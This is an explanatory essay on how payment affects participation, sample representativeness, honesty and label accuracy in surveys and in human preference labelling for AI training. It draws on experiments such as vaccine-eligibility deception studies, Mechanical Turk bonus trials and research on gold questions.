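Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed leverage-saliency theory in 2000 to explain why people agree to answer surveys. Each feature of a survey, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, pushes a person towards or away from taking part. The strength of the push (the leverage) differs between people, and a feature matters only if the person has it in mind when the request arrives (its saliency). The main consequence for payment, according to Singer and Kulka in *Paying Respondents for Survey Participation*, is that money makes up for the absence of other reasons to take part. A retired teacher may answer a survey about schools because she cares about the topic, while her neighbour may answer it for $5.

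The theory predicts that unpaid surveys overrepresent enthusiasts. In the study by Groves and colleagues, payment raised response rates most among people with little involvement in their community. Without payment, these people would have been underrepresented and the survey would have overestimated community involvement.

Soszynski (2024), in *Incentive Impact on Data Quality, Sample Composition, and Respondents’ Topic Interest*, describes a similar pattern in a survey of an American utility's customers about their energy reports. The response rate was 0.9% without payment and 3.0% with a $5 gift card. Among unpaid respondents, 71% said they had read all their reports and 69% expected energy shortages to become a major problem, compared with 57% and 55% of paid respondents. The researchers did not assign payment at random, and after a correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences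 in age and in views on energy shortages remained significant.

A developer that relied on unpaid ratings from chatbot users would face the same difficulty, since people who rate an answer probably care about it more than most. Paying contributors brings in people who care less, but a platform that hides a project's client and purpose behind a code name gives applicants little to consider except the money, so it may attract mainly those most influenced by money.

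### How much payment raises participation

Singer and Kulka summarise two meta-analyses. In 38 mail surveys, enclosing money with the questionnaire (an average of $1.38 in 1989 dollars) raised the response rate by an average of 19.1 percentage points, while promising money on completion had no significant effect. In 39 experiments with telephone and face-to-face surveys, each dollar added about a third of a percentage point, and payment raised response most where few people would have answered without it. Pforr, Blohm and colleagues (2015), in *Are incentive effects on response rates and nonresponse bias*, found broadly similar effects on response in ten experiments in Germany, where people are unusually reluctant to answer surveys.

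A small payment in advance can raise response rates. *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, published in 2026, describes an attempt to reach 200 American doctors who had not answered earlier emails. The experiment offered $200 for completing the survey. A letter alone brought replies from 8.8% of doctors, and a letter with a $2 bill from 35.6%. Enclosing a debit card with no money on it yet, to make the $200 more noticeable, brought replies from 23.3%, though the difference between the bill and the card was not statistically significant. Because $2 is a trivial sum to an emergency physician, the researchers attribute its effect to a sense that one should return a favour.

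AI data platforms pay people after they work and need them to keep working. The closest comparison is a study by Gilsbach, Piepenburg and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Participation in Web Tracking Studies Through Monetary Incentives*, which asked 1,862 Germans to install software that recorded their web browsing for 60 days. Unconditional payment made people more likely to agree, but payment that depended on taking part was better at getting them to install the software and especially to keep it running. About half of those invited agreed, and only half of those who agreed installed it. A platform that counts sign-ups may similarly misjudge who supplies its labels.

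### When payment makes a sample more representative

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in England regularly wrote to a random sample of the population, asking them to complete a questionnaire and return a swab. Young people and those in poor areas were less likely to reply. In autumn 2021 they randomly offered some people shopping vouchers for returning the swab. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, report the results, which were most striking among people aged 18 to 22.

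| Voucher | Returned a swab | Participants with at least one vaccine dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 84.0% |
| £10 | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| £20 | 11.9% | 73.9% |
| £30 | 18.2% | 75.9% |

Just over three quarters of 18- to 22-year-olds in England had received a vaccine dose by then. Without payment, the study attracted too many vaccinated people, who were presumably more interested in health or more trusting of health services. The £20 and £30 vouchers brought in enough unvaccinated people to match the national figure closely. The study's vaccination rates come from few participants, so their margins of error are wide, but the direction is what leverage-saliency theory predicts.

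The £20 voucher also multiplied the response rate by 2.7 in the poorest fifth of areas, compared with 1.8 in the richest fifth. The team later offered vouchers only to age groups that rarely replied. It received about 7,000 fewer swabs than in the previous round, but its estimates were as precise as if it had received more than 10,000 extra, because it no longer had to give so much statistical weight to a small number of young participants.

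Other evidence on low-income respondents is less consistent. Singer and Kulka discuss nine studies from one review. Three suggested that payment brought in more people from underrepresented groups, such as those who were poor or non-white, five found no significant effect on the make-up of the sample, and one had mixed results. In a large US Census Bureau survey, a $20 payment was much more effective at recruiting and retaining poor households than other households.

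Larger sums can attract richer people. When an American study of older people offered $100 per person or $200 per couple to those who had repeatedly refused to take part, those who then agreed had about 25% more wealth and 16% more income than other participants. Singer and Kulka conclude that it takes less money to recruit poorer people, because a small payment is too little for a richer person's time. Both sides of the dispute about unjust inducement could therefore be partly right, since a modest increase in pay may attract more poor people and a large increase more well-off people. However, Halpern's trials did not find that payment appealed more to poorer patients.

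### When payment makes it less representative

In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the first lockdown. It randomly assigned each person a chance, between 0 and 10%, of winning a $110 prepaid card. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) could compare participants with everyone else because the agency also held official records of the whole population's earnings and employment.

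The better chances of winning raised participation from about 46% to 52% but made the sample less typical. Before the lockdown, participants with no chance of a prize had earned 18% more than the population average, and those with the best chances had earned 30% more. Among those with the best chances, 58% had a job after the lockdown began, compared with 50% of the population. Since 57% of the population had been employed beforehand, an analyst who trusted the survey would have concluded that the lockdown had put almost nobody out of work.

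When the researchers checked these people's answers about applying for unemployment benefit against the records, 98% matched, and accuracy hardly varied with the size of the incentive. The error came from who had answered rather than from lying. The usual remedy is to give more weight to groups that are underrepresented by age, education and so on, but this did little to correct the error.

Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, found that payment can also change the mix of opinions in a sample. In a Swiss election study that assigned incentives at random, people who took part only because of the money held more nationalist views than those who would have taken part anyway. Weighting the sample to match the population's characteristics did not account for the difference. The payment may well have made the sample more representative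 by including people an unpaid survey would have missed. But a developer that balances its contributors by age and education can't assume their opinions are balanced too.

Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, let 1,116 people, mostly academics and doctoral students, choose between a $5 gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of $100 and no payment. 18% chose no payment, and the share fell from almost half of those aged 60 or over to about 1% of those under 30. A quarter of the people who won $100 had not redeemed it nine months later. Wages for AI work are far larger, but a platform that recruits mainly by advertising them may still attract fewer older professionals than it would like.

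### How large the distortion can be

A short formula connects who joins with what the data show. Let p be a person's probability of joining, and let y be 1 if she prefers answer A and 0 if she prefers B. In a large sample,

share preferring A in the sample − share preferring A in the population = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance, Cov(p, y), measures how much joining and preferring A vary together. It equals the average of p × y minus the product of the averages of p and y.

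Suppose that half the population is poorer and half is richer. At the wage on offer, 8% of the poorer half and 2% of the richer half join. Answer A appeals to 70% of the poorer people and 50% of the richer ones, whether or not they join. Then

- the average of p is (0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.05
- the average of y is (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60
- the average of p × y is (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.033
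- the covariance is 0.033 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.003
- the bias is 0.003 / 0.05 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

The developer sees 66% of contributors prefer A, although only 60% of the population does. Of 1,000 poorer and 1,000 richer people, 80 poorer and 20 richer people join. Among these 100 contributors, 56 poorer and 10 richer people choose A.

Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the bias if the mix of contributors stays the same. If higher pay doubled both groups' rates of joining, to 16% and 4%, the developer would have twice as many contributors and still see 66%. If it raised the rates to 12% and 8%, the figure would fall to 62%. If it raised only the poorer group's rate, to 16%, the figure would rise to nearly 68%. Higher pay can reduce the bias, leave it unchanged or increase it, as the English and Norwegian experiments illustrate.

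Six points may not matter much when A is the more popular answer, because the reward model will still rank A above B. The difference matters more when preferences are almost evenly split. If 60% of the poorer group and 36% of the richer group prefer A, most of the population (52%) prefers B, but 55% of the contributors choose A. The developer would then train its model towards the less popular answer.

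In the original example, the developer could correct the bias by counting each richer contributor four times. This works only if the richer people who join are typical of richer people in general. Suppose that 65% of the richer people willing to label for this wage prefer A, compared with 50% of all richer people. The unweighted figure is then 69%, and weighting lowers it only to 67.5%. Something like this probably happened in Norway. Survey researchers at least know whom they invited and who refused. A platform that accepts applications from anyone usually has no such list, so it cannot easily estimate p.

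### Whether background predicts labels

If richer and poorer people prefer A equally often, and joining is otherwise unrelated to preference, the covariance between joining and preference is zero and it makes no difference who signs up. This is probably close to true when contributors mark bicycles in photographs, but less likely when they judge whether a joke is offensive.

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 labels from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. The tasks included rating how offensive or polite a text was. People's backgrounds, including their education, helped predict their ratings. For *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues (2024) asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries whether sentences were offensive and found that their judgments differed substantially between regions.

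Contributors' backgrounds can bias an average without being much use for predicting individual answers, so the following result need not conflict with the argument above. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) found that giving a model information about contributors' backgrounds did not make it significantly better at predicting how each person would label toxic comments. In the example above, A is the best guess for poorer people, and no other guess is better for richer ones. Knowing a contributor's income would therefore not improve the guesses, although income causes the entire six-point error.

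None of these three studies measured how income affects choices between chatbot answers, so the 20-point gap in the example is only an illustration. In the energy survey, paid and unpaid respondents disagreed about future energy shortages, but about 78% of each group were satisfied with the reports. This suggests that recruitment affects some judgments more than others. By analogy, developers have more reason to worry about selection when contributors compare answers about immigration than when they rate the clarity of a recipe.

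### Whether paid respondents give worse answers

Payment could also lower the quality of answers from people who would have taken part anyway. The usual concern is satisficing, or giving an answer that is just good enough instead of thinking the question through. One sign is choosing the same rating for every item in a list. In Soszynski's study, paid respondents did this on 19% of the lists and unpaid respondents on 22%, and both groups took about ten minutes to finish. Neither difference was statistically significant.

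Singer and Kulka reached a similar conclusion from earlier studies. People paid in advance, or paid after first refusing, skipped no more questions than others and wrote no less when asked to explain themselves. There was some sign that money put people in a better mood. In a survey of consumer attitudes, people paid in advance answered four of 17 questions differently from others and tended to be more optimistic. But in a survey of college graduates, paid respondents differed on only eight of 148 questions, about as many as one would expect by chance.

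A contributor who felt grateful for her wage might similarly rate a chatbot's answers too generously. This would matter little when she chooses between two answers, since she would tend to overrate both. The findings on effort are harder to apply to AI data work, where contributors paid per task earn more by rushing. Survey respondents typically receive one small payment for one questionnaire, so hurrying gains them little except time.

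### Lying to qualify

Someone who answers carefully may still have lied about who they are. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) measured how often people do this for money, without needing to identify individual liars, in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*.

Researchers invited members of a nationally representative American panel to a one-minute online survey about vaccines, and 2,275 people responded. The invitation stated the payment, but people learned who was eligible only after clicking the link. The researchers had randomly divided them into seven groups.

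In the control group, anyone who had ever had a vaccine qualified for $5. These respondents were also asked whether they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and 52.2% said yes. Their payment didn't depend on the answer, so they had no reason to lie. Three other groups were open only to people with a recent flu vaccine, and the last three only to people without one. Within each set of three, one group was offered $5, one $10 and one $20. Because assignment was random, about 52.2% of every group should actually have had a recent flu vaccine.

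| Payment | Said they were vaccinated when this was required | Estimated share of ineligible people who lied | Said they were vaccinated when this ruled them out | Estimated share of ineligible people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 22.8% | 46.5% | 10.9% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 22.2% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 10.5% |

The 22.8% comes from comparing how many people say they are vaccinated with how many are. Of 1,000 people offered $5 if they are vaccinated, about 522 are and 478 are not. But 631 say they are, so 631 − 522 = 109 must be lying, which is 109 / 478 = 22.8% of those who should have been turned away. When vaccination rules people out, only 465 admit to being vaccinated, so 522 − 465 = 57 have hidden it, which is 57 / 522 = 10.9% of the vaccinated.

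Raising the payment from $5 to $20 made no clear difference to how many people lied. Slightly fewer lied for $20, but the variation was well within what chance would produce. Some people may lie for any sum and others for none, or the others may need more than $20. Every group was paid, including the control group, so the experiment measured the effect of making payment depend on a particular answer. A simple precaution, therefore, is for platforms to ask applicants about their background before revealing which background the project requires.

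The estimates all rest on the 52.2% figure, which has a margin of error of about six points either way. The comparison between groups with opposite requirements doesn't depend on that figure, and those groups differ by 15 to 21 points at every level of pay. A few people may have given false answers to be helpful rather than for the money, though Fernandez Lynch and colleagues consider this unlikely. Lying was also unusually easy, because nobody could check the answers and, unlike in a drug trial, a lie put nobody's health at risk.

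The researchers also looked for signs that respondents who lied had then adjusted their other answers to match, such as by expressing the views they thought a vaccinated person would hold. They found no significant difference in average attitudes. But most people in each eligible group were telling the truth, so the test could easily have missed a change among those who lied.

### Rare skills and borrowed accounts

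In the $5 group that required vaccination, 109 of the 631 people accepted, or 17%, were impostors. That share can be much higher when a project needs people with a rare trait. Suppose a platform wants nurses, who make up 1% of its 1,000 applicants, and a tenth of the other applicants falsely claim to be nurses. It will accept 10 nurses and 99 impostors, so 91% of the people it accepts are not nurses, even though 90% of applicants were honest. Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci described this problem in 2017 and found in experiments on Mechanical Turk that participants often misrepresented themselves to qualify.

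People can gain far more than $20 by lying on AI data platforms. A generalist who falsely claims to be a civil rights attorney could in principle raise her advertised rate from about $50 an hour to $400. Pay and access to work also depend on country. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a 2023 investigation for *New York* magazine and The Verge, Josh Dzieza describes a Kenyan annotator whose account a platform had suspended without his understanding why. He then ran several accounts in different countries, working wherever the pay was best and using ChatGPT to speed up the tasks. His case doesn't show how common this is, and the rate of lying in the vaccine experiment can't be assumed to apply to platforms that check documents and can withhold pay.

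Paid online surveys also attract organised fraud. *Digital Deception*, an article on survey bots, describes automated programs and coordinated groups that fill in the same questionnaire many times. It also explains why researchers keep paying. In one study that recruited through social media, a $15 payment produced 142 genuine responses in 17 hours, with about $339 spent on advertising. Without payment, the study got 24 genuine responses in 60 hours and spent about $1,398 on advertising.

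How much a false identity damages the data depends on the task. Someone who pretends to be a lawyer may approve bad legal advice. A Kenyan using an American's account may label bicycles in images or check arithmetic well, but a developer studying which answers Americans prefer will record his preferences as theirs. He may feel that he has done nothing wrong if the platform pays less for the same work in Kenya. Paying equal rates for equal work would remove that reason to lie, but people could still gain by posing as lawyers.

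Fernandez Lynch and colleagues warn against responding to deception by cutting pay, and recommend objective checks instead. A platform can look up a lawyer's licence or set applicants a test. Neither check works if a real lawyer signs up and then gives someone else the password. To prevent this, the platform has to verify who is working after the account is open, for instance with repeated identity checks or monitoring software like that on Katya's computer. Honest contributors then have to accept the surveillance too.

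## Experiments on pay and the accuracy of labels

A platform that has confirmed Ana's identity still needs her to work carefully, and it can change how much it pays her or what she has to do to be paid. Raising her wage from $15 to $60 an hour changes only the amount, because she earns it whether her labels are good or bad. Offering her an extra $5 if 90% of a sample of her labels are correct adds a condition. Both count as paying more, but experiments have found that their effects differ.

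The early experiments ran on Mechanical Turk, where people earned from a few cents to a couple of dollars for tasks lasting a few minutes. None of the experiments involved chatbot answers.

### More money for the same task

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid people a fixed sum per task and let them stop whenever they liked. People who earned more per task did more tasks, but not better ones. Mason and Watts explain this by anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Another, simpler explanation is that someone who earns a fixed sum per task gains more by starting another task than by improving the current one.

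Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) tested whether the size of a bonus affects workers' performance in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. Workers earned 1 cent per task plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good work. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, in which they had to either click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes or find all five differences between two pictures. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no significant effect on the quality of the work or the time people spent on it.

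Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Some workers had a bonus of 32 cents for the first pair of pictures and 4 cents for the second, while others had 4 cents for both. Between the first task and the second, the change in the number of differences found was 0.62 lower among workers whose bonus fell than among those whose bonus stayed at 4 cents. Raising the bonus from 4 to 32 cents improved performance in both kinds of task.

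Former Scale AI employees described pay that rose and fell with demand. If the experiment's result carries over to such work, a contributor whose rate drops mid-project may work less carefully than one who was always paid the lower rate. But the experiment lasted only minutes, and people may get used to a lower rate over weeks.

### When bonuses improve the work

Later experiments gave different results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 people to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. They offered everyone 50 cents, promised some people another dollar whatever they did, and promised others another dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both bonus groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, at a total of 97 cents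 per worker instead of $1.50.

The unconditional dollar helped, which is surprising given what Mason and Watts had found. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers on Mechanical Turk never regard their pay as unconditional, because a client can reject their work, which costs them the payment and damages the approval rating they need to get other jobs. To test this, the researchers told some workers that finding a single mistake was enough to be paid. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

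Ho and colleagues express the idea as a formula. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximises

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost to her of working at that quality. The two probabilities are her own guesses about whether she will be paid. If she is unsure what the client will accept, a higher base payment gives her more to lose and therefore a reason to take more care. If the task is easy or the instructions make the required standard clear, as in most earlier experiments, more money has little effect. Data workers who are afraid of losing their accounts may also see a conditional payment where their contract describes a flat one.

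The bonus had to be large enough to notice. A bonus of 5 cents on top of 50 cents made little or no difference, which may explain why an earlier experiment with 3-cent bonuses had found so little effect. It may also explain Yin and colleagues' result, because their smallest bonus was four times the base payment and they had no group without a bonus. The target also had to seem achievable. Requiring workers to find every mistake that others had found produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

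Bonuses also worked only for some tasks.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a possible $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes a minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Saying whether two images are identical | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | More correct answers than with any flat payment |
| Copying out handwriting | No | None overall, perhaps a slight gain on the harder page |
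| Transcribing speakers with strong accents | No | None |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. In the audio task they got only 75% of the words right, but trying harder does not help someone who can't make out what a speaker is saying. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help when extra effort produces better work. Their evidence is only a correlation across four tasks, but a platform can check whether slower workers do better in a small pilot at a flat rate.

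In AI data work, a bonus might lead a contributor to check a chatbot's arithmetic more carefully, but it won't help her judge a legal argument if she has no legal training.

Researchers still disagree about how far these findings generalise. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* cites several studies in which pay improved work that a client could check for correctness. *The Wizard of Incentive* (Macsim, 2026), a master's thesis on designing payment schemes, describes the literature as divided on whether money reliably improves data. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because researchers studying other topics often don't report how they paid people.

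### What the platform pays for

Pay that does not depend on quality must depend on something else, such as tasks completed, hours worked or faults found. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared such schemes using a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, and volunteers mark these dips on a graph of the star's brightness. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew where those dips were.

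One experiment randomly assigned 356 workers on Mechanical Turk to one of three payment schemes, with rates adjusted to make hourly earnings similar. Precision is the share of a worker's marks that were on real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the worker marked.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents per mark | 28 | 1.9 | 64% | 49% |
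| 3.3 cents per graph | 21 | 1.4 | 66% | 45% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.3 | 71% | 50% |
| Unpaid volunteers | About 50 | 1.3 | 66% | 52% |

Workers paid for each mark made the most marks and had the lowest precision. Mao and colleagues point out that these workers need not have been dishonest, since a person who earns 2 cents for each dip may sincerely see more dips in an ambiguous graph. Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the minute took over 60% longer than those paid per graph and were the most precise.

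Overall, the volunteers did about as well as the paid workers, and the volunteers' precision fell less as the dips became harder to see. The comparison is rough because the volunteers used a different interface and answered extra questions, but it suggests that paid workers need not be less accurate than unpaid enthusiasts.

If these results carry over to AI data work, developers should expect hasty choices when they pay for each finished comparison, and some reports of nonexistent faults when they pay red-teamers for each fault reported. An hourly wage reduces both problems, unless it comes with tight time limits.

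### Clear rules and a £3 bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a bonus on work closer to that of today's AI contributors. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies, and asked each to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users.

The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and two forms of pay. The vaguest instructions, which the researchers call a standard, required only that a wheelchair user be able to get in without another person's help. The full rules prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres, and required ramps to have a handrail. The incomplete rules left out the handrail and the 2-centimetre limit.

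Every participant received £4.50. Half of the groups could also earn £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. This was a strong incentive. Improving from 75% to 85% accuracy raised a participant's chance of the bonus from a little over 50% to a little over 80%, which increased the expected bonus by nearly 90 pence. The incentive may have seemed even stronger to participants, because their instructions described the base pay as £4.50 an hour and the study took less than five minutes on average.

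| Groups compared | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus available | 80.1% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |

The full rules therefore raised accuracy by 14% relative to the standard, or almost 11 percentage points. Laux and colleagues report that the bonus raised accuracy by 3%, although these averages imply about 2.4%, or 2 points. When each set of instructions is considered separately, the bonus made a significant difference only for people with the full rules. This makes sense if people can aim for accuracy only when they know what counts as accurate.

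People given both the full rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7% according to the draft's results section and 87.5% according to its abstract. The 86.7% figure is more reliable because it appears alongside the detailed results. The peer-reviewed commentary that followed, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al, 2025), gives neither figure in its abstract.

The bonus also slowed people down. Those who could earn it took 3.14 seconds per image, 27% longer than the 2.47 seconds the others took, whereas the full rules added only 15% to the time taken with the standard. Laux and colleagues conclude that clear rules are the cheaper way to improve accuracy, leaving aside the cost of writing them. Contributors also seemed to prefer the rules. Of those given the full rules, 56% said their instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given the standard.

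However, one of the researchers had written the answer key using the full rules, which the other groups never saw. A contributor given the standard might see a gentle ramp without a handrail and decide that a wheelchair user could manage it alone. That may well be true, but her label would count as an error. The incomplete rules left out this kind of detail, and contributors who used them were barely more accurate than those given the standard. The experiment shows that people match a definition better when they know it, but not how much of the 11-point gap came from careless or confused labelling and how much from reasonable disagreement about what barrier-free means.

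### A bonus that did not help

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment and found that offering a bonus did not improve accuracy. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from the table, and asked whether the figure was correct. Everyone earned £1.95, and half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive another 75 pence.

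The researchers suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. An average contributor, with a one-in-ten chance of winning, could expect only 7.5 pence from the bonus on average, and extra care would add a few pence at most. Laux and colleagues' bonus was four times as large, and contributors did not have to compete for it.

Task difficulty may also have affected the results. Contributors caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. As in the audio task, paying people a bonus doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

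Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Some contributors only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one, for no extra pay. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A platform that asks contributors to write a justification only when they reject an answer may discourage rejection in the same way.

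### Paying for care that nobody can see

A preference label usually has no answer key, so a developer can't simply pay for correct ones. Economists analyse such problems with a principal-agent model, in which the principal (here the developer) wants careful work but can't observe how carefully the agent (here the contributor) works. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply the model to preference labels in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. All of them except Cai also worked on *How Humans Help LLMs*.

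In one version of their model, a contributor chooses a level of care, θ, between 0 and 1. The chance that she prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r_A − r_B)))

With θ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a fully careful contributor (θ = 1) chooses A 88% of the time. A contributor with θ = 0.5 chooses A 73% of the time, and one with θ = 0 chooses at random.

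The developer first offers a contract, such as a base payment with a bonus for passing a test on some of the labels. The contributor then chooses the level of care that is best for her, given the pay she expects and the effort required. For the contract to work, she must prefer it to turning down the job, and the level of care the developer wants must be the one she would choose.

Testing more labels makes the result depend less on luck, which should help the developer because contributors dislike gambling with their pay. But a contributor who would pass comfortably can take a little less care and still expect the bonus. As the test becomes more precise, she can safely work closer to the pass mark, where luck still matters. In ordinary statistical testing, the probability of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of checked items grows. Here the uncertainty falls much more slowly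 because the contributor adapts to the test, which is why the binary contracts described earlier approach the ideal so slowly.

The rewards r_A and r_B in this model are the same for everyone, so a careful contributor with unusual tastes looks just like one who is not paying attention.

### Hidden test questions

A gold question is an item that has an answer fixed in advance and that a platform hides among ordinary items to check a contributor's work. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for good gold questions. Almost everyone who thinks about the question should agree on the answer, since otherwise a wrong answer proves little about the contributor's work. The question should also look like all the others, so that contributors don't make an effort only on gold questions.

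To find gold questions, they use a reward model to select the comparisons for which it most strongly favours one answer. They tested this on six datasets of human preferences. For most of the datasets, in the 10% of comparisons about which the model was most certain, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time. They recommend having experts check the selection and using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions, partly because contributors may learn to recognise a small set.

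They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Some of the gold questions were realistic comparisons chosen in this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common check in surveys. People who got all the realistic gold questions right were considerably more accurate on the other items than people who missed any. The gap was smaller for the questions with instructions, which are easy to spot.

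Realistic gold questions therefore seem better at identifying careful contributors, but this does not show that paying people for correct answers makes them more careful. The researchers also measured quality by accuracy on the ordinary comparisons, which assumes that those comparisons have right answers too.

### How a bonus can reward conformity

Suppose a platform hides two gold questions in a batch of chatbot comparisons and pays 50 pence to anyone who gives the expected answer to both. If the answers are independent, the chance of earning the bonus is the square of the chance of giving the expected answer to a single gold question.

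| How the contributor answers | Chance of matching one | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | £0.125 |
| Judges carefully and has typical tastes | 0.9 | 0.81 | £0.405 |
| Judges carefully and often disagrees with the expected answer | 0.6 | 0.36 | £0.18 |
| Ignores her own view and predicts the expected answer | 0.9 | 0.81 | £0.405 |

The bonus works as the platform intends for a worker with typical tastes, who earns 28 pence more on average by taking care than by clicking at random. A worker with atypical tastes who takes just as much care and reports her preferences sincerely gains only 5.5 pence. She would gain another 22.5 pence by predicting what the platform wants instead of reporting her own preference.

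Using more gold questions makes this worse. With 20 of them and a pass mark of 16, someone who clicks at random has less than a 1% chance of the bonus, so the test is much better at catching carelessness. But the sincere dissenter's chance falls from 36% with two questions to about 5%, while someone who predicts the expected answer 90% of the time passes in about 96% of cases.

Good gold questions look like ordinary ones, so a rater who disagrees with the expected answers can't tell which questions she can safely answer honestly. To be sure of her bonus, she has to give the expected answer to every question. An instruction to select the first option is a weaker test of care, but she can follow it without misreporting a preference.

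Checking her labels against an expert's can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show that the chance of agreement on a comparison is

1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2)

where η is the probability that the contributor considers the item properly, p is the probability that she then prefers answer A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. Suppose the expert prefers A 80% of the time and the contributor, on reflection, only 30%. If she always thinks carefully, they agree 38% of the time. If she tosses a coin, they agree 50% of the time. A bonus for agreement would pay her more for not thinking.

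A dissenter may not care about losing a few pence, but if she fails too many checks and loses access to the platform, she disappears from the data. The remaining contributors then agree with each other more, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in quality. The risk is greatest if the platform uses a reward model to select its gold questions, because the expected answers then come from what earlier contributors preferred.

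Conformity is appropriate when a developer wants contributors to apply a written policy, for example by deciding whether an answer gives medical advice without a warning. The expected answer then follows from the policy, and someone who sets aside her own view is doing the job correctly. Laux and colleagues' full rules worked this way. Conformity becomes a problem when a developer treats the labels as evidence of what people like. *Whose truth is it anyway* (2025) describes a similar assumption in text analysis, where researchers often take for granted that a text has a single correct interpretation.

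A bonus can improve accuracy when a question has a right answer that contributors can find by trying harder, but it may reward them for hiding their opinions when the developer wants to know what they think.

### Scoring contributors against each other

In 2004 the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way of rewarding honest opinions without an answer key, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. The main part of the score is

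score for an answer = ln(share who chose it / average share predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if most people chose something else. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of contributors prefer the stiff wedding email, but on average contributors predicted that only 25% would. Everyone who chose it scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. Those who chose the warm email score ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, although they are in the majority.

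The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. If Ana prefers the stiff email, she will probably give a higher estimate of its popularity than someone who prefers the warm one. She therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her preference, so an honest answer looks like her best choice. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if the others are honest too, there are many respondents, and they all start from the same beliefs about the population.

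Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes a summary of an experiment in which Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 ways of motivating workers on Mechanical Turk. The two most successful were Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Bayesian truth serum raised that average by almost half an answer, and the penalty had about the same effect.

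These questions had correct answers, so the experiment shows that both schemes can make people more accurate, but not that Bayesian truth serum protects unusual opinions. A penalty for disagreement directly encourages conformity, and it did equally well because the majority is often right about questions of fact. To tell the two schemes apart, researchers would need to ask questions of taste and find out separately what people really preferred.

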